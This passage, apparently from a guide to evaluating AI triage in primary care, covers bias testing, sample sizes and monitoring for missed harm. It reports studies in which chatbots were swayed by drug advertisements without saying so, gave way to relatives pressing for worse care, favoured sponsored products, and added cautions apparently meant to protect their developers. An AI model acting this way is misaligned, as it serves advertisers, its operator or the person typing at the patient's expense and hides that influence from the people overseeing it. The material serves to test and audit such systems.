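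The language models that Omar and colleagues tested sent Black patients to urgent care more often, while the nurses rated Black patients as less urgent. These biases run in opposite directions, although Srirag and colleagues describe the models' bias as mirroring the nurses'. The difference matters when a buyer chooses how to repair a system. A classifier trained on nurses' ratings would probably learn to give Hispanic patients with chest pain lower priority, much as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied learned a bias from unequal spending. An off-the-shelf chatbot might make the opposite error. Joseph and colleagues think software could make triage fairer if its developers deal with the disparities in their data. To check, a buyer has to compare both the software's ratings and the nurses' with what turned out to be wrong with the patients, since agreement between the two may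 only mean that they share a bias.

### When more urgent care is worse service

Extra caution benefits a patient who really has an emergency, but it can harm other patients. Suppose a lesbian woman reports a tight chest and the chatbot suggests a mental health assessment that it would not have suggested to anyone else. She loses time, may have to pay for the assessment, and could reasonably conclude that the service treats her sexuality as an illness. The assessment also goes into her record. Psychiatric history has led language models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, so an unnecessary assessment could make a real emergency easier to dismiss later.

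Many people do what the software tells them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study in which 60% of the users whom an app over-triaged intended to follow its advice. If a system over-triages homeless patients, they spend more nights in waiting rooms unnecessarily, and staff who notice the pattern may start to discount its warnings about them. An evaluator should therefore report under-triage and over-triage separately for each group. In a single average urgency score, the two errors can cancel out, so a group that suffers more of both could appear to be treated equally.

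### When the symptoms are the same but the words are not

A paired test keeps the patient's description fixed, so it can't show whether the system has trouble with how different groups describe their symptoms. To test this, the evaluator should recruit people from each group and ask them to explain the same cases as they would to a doctor. The groups might include older people, people with limited English, people who struggle with reading, and people who dictate to their phones. A clinician then checks which facts each description contains. If a fact is missing, the evaluator should record whether the system asked about it.

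*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) supports the concern about wording. It compared language models with clinicians on cases whose tone or style had changed while the clinical content stayed the same, and the models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. Presentation also affected the clinicians, who recommended fewer resources and more self-care when the same information came as a summary or as a conversation with a chatbot.

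There is less evidence from real patients. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) report that reviews of symptom checkers in several countries found frequent disagreements with clinicians, particularly for people using a second language and people with several illnesses. They add that developers' data often include too few older adults, whose symptoms may be atypical. But language models could also improve on older software here. A model can recognise "feeling pressure in chest" as possible angina, whereas with a fixed list of complaints the patient has to find the right entry.

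Fixed questions also work less well for people with low health literacy. A question tree may ask whether the pain "radiates", and a woman whose pain does spread may answer no because she doesn't know the word. The software will still follow its rules correctly, and nothing in the log will look unusual. Testers can find such questions by asking a few people to explain each one in their own words.

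The way staff write about patients can also affect triage. In one of the audits summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, stigmatising language about patients shifted the models towards less aggressive treatment, and more of it had a larger effect. A triage system that reads medical records, like the one on trial in Sussex, could be influenced by a remark such as "claims to be in pain" that a doctor wrote years ago. The tester can check for this by running the same case with a neutral record.

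### Patients who never finish the form

Shaw and colleagues list the obstacles at the NHS's digital front doors: limited digital skills, language barriers, disability, unstable internet access and complicated social circumstances. Even confident users encounter forms that time out, follow illogical decision trees, or require good eyesight and steady hands. As a result, the benefits of digital triage have been uneven. This has raised fears of a "digital inverse care law", in which the people who most need care have the most trouble using digital routes to it. A systematic review cited by Alamoudi and colleagues found that younger, richer and better-educated patients used internet consultations with GPs more often, although the effect on their health was uncertain.

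Other patients find the digital route easier. A deaf man may much prefer a form to a telephone queue, and someone who finds travel painful can save a journey. If enough people move online, those who still telephone could also get through sooner, provided the practice keeps enough staff on the phones.

People who give up on the form are not counted in the supplier's accuracy figures. Suppose 100 patients with poor eyesight try to use the form in an emergency. Thirty abandon it, and the software sends 95% of the other 70 to urgent care. The supplier can truthfully report a sensitivity of 95%, but the software has sent only about 67 of the 100 to urgent care. What happened to the 30 who gave up depends on whether they could reach a person.

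A simple first test is to fill in the form with a screen reader, with one hand, on an old phone with a poor connection, and in each language the service officially supports. Once the system is running, the practice can compare patients who complete the form with all its registered patients by age, first language, disability and neighbourhood. It should also log the question at which people stop, phone a sample of them, and compare how long urgent patients wait depending on how they contact the practice. A low share of older users is not a problem in itself if older patients get equally prompt care by phone.

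### How equal accuracy hides unequal sensitivity

Software can be equally accurate for every group and still serve some groups worse, so a supplier's table showing equal accuracy is not enough. The invented figures below give an example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emergencies | 200 | 200 |
| Emergencies sent to urgent care | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) |
| Non-emergencies correctly held back | 7,840 (80.0%) | 7,880 (80.4%) |
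| Overall accuracy | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 60 |

The software misses three times as many emergencies in Group B, but it also makes 40 fewer unnecessary referrals there, so the totals match.

Overall sensitivity can mislead in the same way. In an invented example from Alamoudi and colleagues, sensitivity for White patients is 90% in the least deprived areas and 83% in the most deprived. For minority patients, it is 78% in the least deprived areas and 69% in the most deprived. Pooling the four groups gives 83%. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating whenever the gap between groups exceeds 5 percentage points or any group falls below 80%. The pooled figure is above 80%, even though two of the four groups are below it.

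### How many emergencies a comparison needs

A gap between two groups may be due to chance, and ruling that out takes many more emergencies than most studies contain. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other. The number of emergencies needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the gap. If 2% of contacts are emergencies, each group needs about 9,800 contacts to include 196 emergencies.

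Because the formula squares the gap, the number of emergencies needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680 emergencies per group, or 34,000 contacts. A service that adopts the 5-point limit but has only 100 emergencies from each group will therefore raise many false alarms and miss many real gaps.

Differences are even harder to detect for minority groups. If a group makes up 5% of contacts, the majority supplies more than enough emergencies, which reduces the number needed from the minority to about 130. But collecting those 130 would take 6,500 contacts from the group and 130,000 overall. English practices received an average of about 1,000 clinical requests each through online forms in July 2026, so one practice would need more than ten years. Two hundred practices pooling their records could collect enough in a month, if somebody also followed up the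 patients whom the software did not escalate.

Published studies fall far short of this. In their systematic review, Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of automated triage with real patients in primary care and found only four, all of systems that used fixed rules or decision trees. None of the studies compared accuracy between social groups or recorded patients' language, education or disability. Three mentioned digital literacy as a possible barrier, but none measured it.

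Two of the studies had enough demographic data for a comparison, according to the review, but they had too few emergencies. One included 10, and the other measured sensitivity on 16 patients who went to an emergency department, which is too few to compare by race. Paired tests are valuable partly because a tester can write as many emergencies as the comparison needs. They can't replace the count in real patients, though, because they don't account for people who gave up.

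A study large enough to help is under way in England. The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* is a four-year project with the supplier of Patchs, an online consultation system with optional AI triage. It is expected to include 226,821 patients. If 2% of them had emergencies, a group making up 5% of patients would account for about 227 of those emergencies, enough to detect a 10-point gap. A group making up 1% would account for only about 45. The patients will also be split across four stages, so the real numbers could be much lower.

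The researchers will check fairness at each of the study's four stages, for example by comparing ethnic groups. They first examine how practices triage without the AI. They then build new models using four methods, from simple regression to a large language model, and test them in different regions. In the third stage, the best models run in the background at practices that have the AI switched off, so the predictions can't affect care. Finally, practices that already use AI triage receive the improved version, and the researchers measure how often staff and patients agree with it. The University of Manchester was still recruiting in May 2026, and the trial registry lists no results.

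The background stage is a particularly good design because it can expose unequal errors before they reach patients. The reference label is less reassuring because the study mainly tests whether a model can replicate clinicians' triage decisions. If staff have been giving patients with limited English later appointments than they need, a model that did the same would be scored as correct. Linking the predictions to emergency visits and hospital admissions over the following week would help reveal this pattern, although it would miss patients who became seriously ill and never reached a hospital.

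## Testing whether anyone other than the patient sways the advice

A paired test can also show whether a system favours someone other than the patient. The tester keeps the case of the woman with the tight chest the same and changes something about an advertiser, her insurer or the clinic. An advertisement for antacids above her message doesn't change her risk of a heart attack, so it shouldn't change the urgency of the advice.

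### What to change and what to hold still

Some of these details can legitimately change part of the answer, such as where she should go, so the tester has to decide beforehand which parts may change.

| Detail in the test version | Comparison version | What may change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for an antacid | An advertisement for umbrellas | Nothing | Fewer patients sent to hospital |
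| The patient's insurer | A different insurer | Which hospital she goes to, and any warning about the bill | A less urgent disposition |
| The clinic is full today | The clinic has free appointments | Where she goes | A later time frame |
| The operator's own virtual clinic is an option | Another company's clinic, with the same price and wait | Nothing | More patients sent there when the operator owns it |

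The comparison version matters because almost any change in the text can change a chatbot's answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* describes a test of three chatbots on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. All three committed to an answer in every case written in the third person. When a patient anxious about treatment described the case in the first person, Claude declined to commit on 13 of the 67. A tester who compared a dry case with one that contained a chatty advertisement might therefore blame the advertiser for a change caused by the chatty style.

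The tester should also repeat some unchanged cases to measure random variation, as in tests for bias between groups. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, for example, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four hospital dilemmas to six models in five separate sessions each.

### Forty changed answers out of 400

Suppose a tester runs 400 different cases twice, once with a note that the clinic has free appointments and once with a note that it is full. The disposition stays the same in 360 cases. With the full-clinic note, it becomes less urgent in 30 cases and more urgent in 10.

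If the note had no effect, the 40 changes should split about 20 to 20. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

χ² = (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002), so the note almost certainly made the advice less urgent. The 360 unchanged cases don't enter that calculation, but they do count towards the size of the effect, which is a net shift of 20 cases in 400, or 5%. If a service had 1,000 similar patients in a week when the clinic was full, about 50 more of them would be told to wait.

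The tester should then read the 30 cases. The service may be able to accept the result if most of them moved from a routine appointment to a pharmacist, but not if even five moved from the emergency department to a next-day appointment.

A small test can easily miss a shift like this one. To detect a three-to-one split four times out of five, the tester needs about 29 changed answers, which means about 290 vignettes if one answer in ten changes. Sixty vignettes would produce only about six changed answers, and even a five-to-one split among those could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.22).

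Counting moves up and down can also miss a system that pulls patients towards the middle. Suppose that when the operator owns the virtual clinic, 20 patients move down to it from the emergency department and 20 move up to it from self-care. McNemar's statistic for urgency is zero, but the operator has gained 40 visits, half of them from people who should have been in hospital. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation for whether the system sent the patient to the operator's clinic. With 40 changes in one direction and none in the other, the statistic is 40.

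### Drug advertisements placed before the question

Some of the best evidence of outside influence on medical chatbots concerns the choice of medicine rather than triage. In November 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study led by Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai that tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by physicians. The models received each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs, and the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*).

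Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

The effect depended heavily on the developer. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, but no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. These were the versions available in February 2026, so a buyer should repeat the test on the model being offered.

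Asking the chatbot to explain its answers would not have reliably exposed the advertisement's influence. Only 29.9% of a subset of free-text responses mentioned the advertisement, but responses that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. Mentioning the advertisement also did not seem to show that it had swayed the model, since Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it most often (56%) but was among the models it did not clearly sway.

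The study did not show that advertising makes chatbots recommend bad treatment. The advertisements often shifted recommendations among drugs that were all suitable, and they did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The researchers did not measure what patients or doctors did next, what the drugs cost or whether anyone's health changed. Each conversation had a single question, and nobody asked the models how soon a patient should be seen.

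An antacid advertisement might therefore change the advice little for a clear heart attack and more for a borderline case, as comments from friends and relatives did with ChatGPT Health. This is a guess until somebody tests it. If the company shows the advertisement beside the conversation and keeps it out of the text the model receives, it can still sway the patient but not the model. A buyer should ask whether the model receives the advertisement, and check the answer.

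### When every answer is acceptable

Most of those responses could have received full marks on an ordinary accuracy test, since a good doctor might have prescribed either drug. Many triage cases also have more than one acceptable answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of their vignettes.

In a test of 200 invented cases where going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours are both acceptable, a system could send 100 patients to hospital when they name one insurer and 60 when they name another, and score 100% both times. Among real patients, that difference would mean slower care for 40 people because of their insurer. If one in 20 of them had an emergency, two people would be at home who would otherwise have been in hospital.

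Advice that changes because of an outside interest is biased, even if each disposition is defensible by itself. A tester should therefore score whether the disposition changed as well as whether it was right, and include plenty of borderline cases, where an outside interest can change the advice without producing an obvious error.

### A chatbot that warned about medicines but not tests

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied this kind of tilt in real appointments. They worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in the summer of 2025, and randomly assigned 117 of its doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed one. Half of the online bookings with exposed doctors included a link to a chatbot that discussed the patient's symptoms before the visit. No other bookings included the link. The researchers could therefore compare patients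 of the same doctor with and without the link, and also check whether doctors began to treat everyone differently.

The researchers analysed 11,666 completed visits with exposed doctors. Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. In those conversations, the chatbot usually brought up treatment, not the patient. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4% of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 58.9% of its replies. It attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. In 94.5% of its mentions of diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution.

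Care at the visits changed in the same direction. In figures not adjusted for who used the link, 87% of visits ended in a prescription and 23% included a test.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
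| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The right-hand column is roughly the left-hand one divided by 0.171, the share who used the chatbot. This calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and the results apply only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer. Those patients were more often young, male and employed. The drop in return visits was only marginally significant, and total spending did not change detectably. Doctors did not change how they treated patients without the link.

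None of this proves that the chatbot steered patients badly. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that if software that helps people decide on treatment works, they should choose differently from people without it. Fewer antibiotics may well be good for patients in a country where overprescribing is well documented. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether patients were better off.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the tilt comes from developers protecting themselves. A developer might face a claim if someone takes a medicine that its chatbot recommended, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims. Chen and colleagues also sent patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99%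 of mentions, but for medicines the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. They argue that the models would not differ so much if the caution simply reflected medical evidence.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it randomised access to a chatbot, not the developer's exposure to lawsuits. Ordinary good practice would produce much of the same pattern. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause, and the sensible reply is often to recommend a test. A doctor who was answering by text and couldn't examine the patient would also hesitate to name an antibiotic.

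Part of the gap also comes from how replies were counted. A reply was "cautious" if it mentioned side effects, and most medicines have more side effects than a blood test. Phrasing also explains some of the difference between models. GPT-4o often wrote that the doctor might prescribe something, which counted as a recommendation without caution and helped put its rate above half.

Training text is another possible explanation, since a model trained on thousands of drug leaflets may repeat their warnings even if nobody intended it to. The hospital's financial interest could also explain the pattern, because its income depends on the volume of services and it makes no profit on medicines. But the six other models leaned the same way and had no connection with the hospital. They included Chinese and American products, whose developers face different courts. Shared medical habits explain this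 similarity slightly better than fear of any particular law does, though companies in both countries may want to avoid being sued.

Asking about unnecessary CT scans could help show whether the model's caution is medical or meant to protect its developer. A medically cautious adviser would warn about radiation and false alarms, while one designed only to protect its developer would have little reason to. Researchers could also have doctors answer the same messages, or tell the model that the hospital accepts legal responsibility for the advice. If the caution is medical, telling the model this should not change its advice.

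ChatGPT Health usually under-triaged the patient with the asthma attack, even though fear of lawsuits ought to make a chatbot send too many people to hospital. Whatever effect liability has on advice about medicines, a buyer can't rely on it to make a chatbot careful about emergencies.

### When the person typing is not the patient

The daughter of the woman with the tight chest may be the one using the system, and she may have work in the morning and a long drive to the hospital. Her worries deserve an answer, but they have no bearing on whether her mother is having a heart attack.

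Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this situation with 450 cases, split equally among older people, children and animals. In each case, a simulated relative or pet owner asked for advice over up to five messages. The researchers kept the facts about the patient the same and tried 13 combinations of what the person wanted and how they expressed it. In one, the person asked a neutral question. In another, they requested the right care, and in others they requested a specific option that was worse for the patient.

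Most of the models gave appropriate advice in 88.0% to 96.4% of neutral first replies. The weakest, Qwen 3 8B, did so in 74.4%. The table shows how often four of the models gave inappropriate advice by the fifth reply, among cases the model had first answered appropriately.

| Model | Neutral questions | Request for the right care | Request for worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 2.6% | 33.9% |
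| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 16.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 20.9% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 37.5% |

Requests for the right care made almost no difference, so the damage came from what people asked for rather than from their having a preference. Much of the damage came early, with Claude Sonnet 5 giving way in 7.1% of cases by its first reply and in 42.0% by its second. A test that stops at one message would therefore miss most of the problem.

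These rates are probably too high. A language model judged the replies and found that a bad request raised the failure rate by 46.7 points, but two medical trainees who checked a matched sample found increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points. The simulated relatives were also unusually stubborn, and a third of the patients were animals. Still, the trainees also found an increase, which matters more to a buyer than its size.

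In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues had the patient make the same bad request as the adult child. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference well within chance. Who makes the request should matter, even if the plan is equally bad either way. A competent woman may refuse to go to hospital, but her daughter may not refuse for her just because the drive is inconvenient. A system should at least find out what the patient wants. When a relative asked for worse care, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where they gave way and 17.5% of the final replies where they held firm.

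Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases where the parent also pressed the request in a particular way, the instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%.

Practical obstacles are the best opening for a triage test, because combining them with a bad request produced the most failures in every model. The daughter could write that her mother's chest has been tight since supper, but that she can't drive her tonight and would rather wait for the GP. Her being unable to drive is a reason to suggest an ambulance rather than waiting until Monday.

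### Sellers among the sources

A company can influence a chatbot without paying its owner if the chatbot searches the web and finds the company's pages. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. For-profit businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%.

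Links to sellers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini and 24% from ChatGPT, but only 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. So a chatbot can answer such questions with hardly any links to sellers, and if a supplier's product gives many, a buyer can reasonably ask why.

About one in six of the sellers' links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe those clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in search results.

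A chatbot can link to a clinic without endorsing its claims, and the researchers chose a subject with unusually aggressive sellers. They also did not ask how urgently anyone needed care. For a front-door system that searches the web, a tester can measure the effect on triage by running each case twice, once with normal search results and once with the sellers' pages removed. A parent who asks about a child's new seizures should get the same urgent advice both times.

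### Instructions from the operator

The operator can influence the advice more directly, because it writes the system prompt. Studies that directly test how a prompt favouring the operator's own clinic, or mentioning a shortage of appointments, affects triage or the choice of service are hard to find, but several have tested something similar.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, includes a scenario in which the large hospitals are nearly full. The scenario changes only the scoring, which penalizes unnecessary referrals more heavily. Every model gets the same prompt, so the result can help someone choose a model for a crowded system but can't show whether a model rates a patient as less urgent when told that hospitals are crowded. Weilnhammer and colleagues changed the system prompt in a further check on psychiatric triage, but they only removed the definitions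 of the urgency levels, to see whether the wording explained their results. They didn't give the operator any interest in the outcome.

Commercial instructions have had more attention in advertising. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between what helps the user and what earns the company money, such as when a sponsored product costs more but is otherwise equal. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) reports that most of the models favored the company in a variety of situations, and that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time.

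Yamin and colleagues found that some models change their triage threshold when the prompt includes how bad a missed emergency is. Together, these results make it likely that a commercial instruction could change triage, but they don't show how often it would, or whether models would still follow one when the patient's life was at stake.

A buyer with access to a product's prompt can test in an afternoon whether the operator's interests sway its advice. The tester runs the same few hundred cases with the real prompt, with every sentence about the operator's services removed, and with those sentences rewritten to name a competitor. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them. If the supplier won't allow this test, the buyer can compare the finished product with the same underlying model under a plain prompt, though any difference could have several causes.

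### What a stable answer leaves open

A system can pass all of these tests and still serve someone other than the patient. Suppose an operator is paid to reduce visits and sets the threshold at 20% for everyone. The woman with the tight chest is then told to stay home whether the clinic is full or empty, whoever insures her and whatever advertisement she sees.

Paired tests can't reveal a bias that is present in both versions. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models strongly favoured well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially raised costs in a simulation. The preference was already in the models, so it appeared without any advertisement. The researchers could detect it only by comparing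 the models' choices with something external. For triage, the equivalent is to compare the advice with clinicians' reference labels and what later happened to the patients.

An unstable answer also does not prove bad intent. The models in Omar's study favoured the advertised drug without being told to, and such a result may surprise the developer too. An investigator needs the system prompt, the threshold's history and the contract's targets to learn what the operator intended. The tests show what the system does under the conditions the tester varied, provided that the supplier gave the tester the same version patients use.

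## Monitoring a system in use for missed harm

Suppose a practice starts using a system it has tested, and one Sunday night the system tells the woman with the tight chest to take an antacid. The practice's log shows a completed request with a disposition of self-care. She may feel fine on Monday, or she may call an ambulance and go to a hospital that shares no records with the practice, give up on getting help, or die. The log entry is the same in every case because nobody examined her to make a diagnosis.

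Over-triage leaves much better evidence than under-triage. If the system sends a patient to hospital and the tests are normal, a doctor records that the same night. A service that relies on its own records will therefore count many of its unnecessary referrals and hardly any of its missed emergencies. Managers who try to reduce the errors they can see will keep raising the threshold for referral, and the records will appear to support that decision.

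Published research does little to fill the gap. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the other three, on primary care, relied on vignettes or interviews. Developers typically validate a model once, and few studies test for drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients, their language or their risks change.

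### Recovering the missing outcomes

The cheapest way to find missed harm is to link records. The service searches hospital and death records for everyone the system directed to self-care, a pharmacist or a later appointment. Sexton (2025) used this approach to judge the safety and accuracy of England's telephone triage against patients' later use of emergency departments and inpatient care.

The service should choose the events and time limits before looking at the data. Reasonable choices might be an emergency department visit within three days, an emergency admission within seven and a death within thirty. A shorter limit misses illnesses that develop slowly, while a longer one picks up more events unrelated to the original complaint.

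Linked records still need interpreting. If the woman breaks her wrist on Tuesday, her hospital visit is not evidence for or against Sunday's advice. If she goes to hospital because the pain has spread to her arm, as the system told her to, the safety-netting worked, even though the disposition may have been wrong. If she has a small heart attack at home and never seeks care, hospital records won't include it.

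To find missed harm, a clinician has to phone a random sample of the people the system turned away. The sample must be random rather than drawn from complaints, because complaints come from people who are well enough to complain and know that something went wrong. The first call should come within a day, while it can still help someone whose emergency the system missed. A second call two weeks later can establish what the illness turned out to be. The sample should also include people who abandoned the questions halfway.

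Suppose a nurse rings 300 patients, and the 210 who answer are all fine. The other 90 may be at work, but they are also the group most likely to include someone in intensive care. The service should search for those 90 in the hospital and death records before it reports a miss rate.

The two methods can also be used to check each other. Suppose the callbacks find 10 missed emergencies, 7 of which had already been identified through linked records. Linkage then appears to find about 70% of misses, so if it found 28 in total, the true number is probably around 40. With only ten cases, anything from about 30 to 80 is plausible, but even the low end is more than the 28 found through linkage.

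Finally, two clinicians should review the possible misses, mixed with similar cases that ended well. They should see only the information available at the time, and not what the system advised or what happened to the patients. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a heart attack will find the warning signs obvious.

Once the reviewers have recorded their dispositions, they can learn the outcomes and sort the misses by cause. A patient may have reported sweating that the system ignored, she may have had sweating that she would have reported if asked, or she may have had no warning signs when she used the system. The first two causes call for different repairs to the software. The third may call for better safety-netting, but it is not evidence that the software made an avoidable mistake.

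### How many patients to call back

In the earlier example of 10,000 contacts, Setting A turned away 6,870 people, of whom 10 (0.15%) had emergencies. Setting B turned away 8,860, of whom 40 (0.45%) had emergencies. Suppose a service doesn't know which of these rates it has, and rings 300 of the people it turned away to find out.

If none of the 300 had an emergency, the true rate is probably below about 1%, just as with a perfect score on 300 vignettes. Both settings are well below that, and 300 callbacks would find no misses about 64% of the time under Setting A and 26% of the time under Setting B. A supplier who reports "300 patients followed up, no missed emergencies" has ruled out a disastrous miss rate, but a system that misses four times as many emergencies as it needs to could easily produce the same result.

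Telling the two settings apart takes far more calls. By the formula used earlier to compare two groups of patients, the number needed for each setting is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0045 × 0.9955] ÷ (0.0045 − 0.0015)² ≈ 5,200

The service would expect to find about 8 missed emergencies among the first 5,200 patients and 23 among the second 5,200. At ten minutes each, the calls for each setting would take nearly 900 hours, or about half a year of one clinician's time. Comparing groups of patients would take even longer.

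A service can find missed emergencies with far fewer calls if it calls a larger share of the patients it is most likely to have missed. Suppose that under Setting B, 1,000 of the 8,860 people turned away had a risk estimate just below the threshold, and that 30 of the 40 missed emergencies were among them. Calling 300 people from this group would uncover about nine misses, compared with one or two from 300 calls spread across everyone turned away.

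The service still has to ring some of the other 7,860, because the most worrying emergencies are those the software confidently rated as trivial. It must also weight the results. If it calls 300 people from each group, each miss near the threshold represents about 3 in the full group, and each miss elsewhere represents about 26. One unexpected case among the low-risk patients could therefore nearly double the estimate, and if one turns up, the service should make more calls before drawing a conclusion.

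Few practices could do this alone. A national service could, and the triage tool planned for the NHS App should handle enough requests.

### Measures to read in pairs

Callbacks and linked records take weeks, while figures on waits and calls arrive daily. A manager can get an earlier warning by pairing each measure of throughput with one that would get worse if the gain were harming patients.

| Throughput measure | Partner measure | If patients benefit | Warning sign |
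|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Repeat contacts about the same problem within a week | Both fall | Waits fall and repeat contacts rise |
| Telephone calls avoided | Requests that patients abandon or cancel | Calls fall and abandoned requests don't rise | Calls fall because people give up |
| Share of requests handled without staff | Staff corrections, including those in a random sample | Automation rises and the sample shows no more errors | Routine corrections stop but the sample still shows errors |

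The count of repeat contacts should include contact with pharmacies, NHS 111 and emergency departments. A practice that counts only its own appointments will record an improvement whenever a dissatisfied patient goes to hospital instead of coming back.

Phone calls can also fall while total demand rises. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, an analysis by the blogger amcunningham72 of public data on about 6,000 English practices, found that digital triage was associated with a lighter morning rush on the phones but higher total morning demand. Patient satisfaction was markedly lower, while clinical outcomes were mostly similar. Cancer detection was better in the most deprived areas, and slightly fewer people met their diabetes treatment targets. Practices that adopt digital triage may differ from others in many ways, so these patterns don't establish its effects.

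The log does not record all demand. Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* advertises that its Smart Triage software can switch off online access automatically when no same-day appointments remain. It adds that practices typically have more same-day appointments after a few months. But if the form closes at nine, the records will contain no later requests, and a busy day may look quiet. The practice should log every closure and check whether its patients made more telephone calls and emergency visits while the form was closed.

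Staff corrections are the hardest of these measures to interpret. In Sweden, primary care staff interviewed for *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* often only glanced at the software's report. Those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own description, and some found the list of possible diagnoses overwhelming or irrelevant. Staff like these might leave a wrong suggestion uncorrected because they weren't using it. That is why the table includes a random sample that clinicians judge without seeing the software's answer.

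### Smart Triage at one practice

Supporters of Smart Triage often quote a cut in waits from 11 days to 3, a figure that comes from one practice, the Groves Medical Centre in Surrey and south-west London. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) reports that Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, part of a network of regional innovation bodies, funded the evaluation. Unity Insights carried it out between October 2023 and February 2024. The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention, making it one of the clearest examples of automated gatekeeping in English general practice. Suwar's *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (2024) reports that the software uses rules the practice can customise and no machine learning.

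The 73% cut in waits applies only to appointments that patients book ahead. Over the same period, requests for same-day appointments fell from over 62% of the total to 19%. We can see how much this matters by imagining 100 patients before the change and 100 after, and assuming that everyone who asked for a same-day appointment got one.

| | Same day | Booked ahead | Average wait for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
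| Before | 62 patients, no wait | 38 patients, 11 days | 4.2 days |
| After | 19 patients, no wait | 81 patients, 3 days | 2.4 days |

On these assumptions, the average wait falls by about 42%, which is still a substantial improvement. But 43 patients who would have been seen the same day now wait three days. Most of them lose nothing if they asked for a same-day appointment only because they could not get any other kind. However, if a few had early sepsis, the delay harms them even though the average wait is shorter. An evaluator should follow up those 43 patients first.

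Sources also disagree about the size of this shift. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports a 69% drop in same-day appointments, which matches a fall from 62% to 19%. Suwar's slides give a 32% drop.

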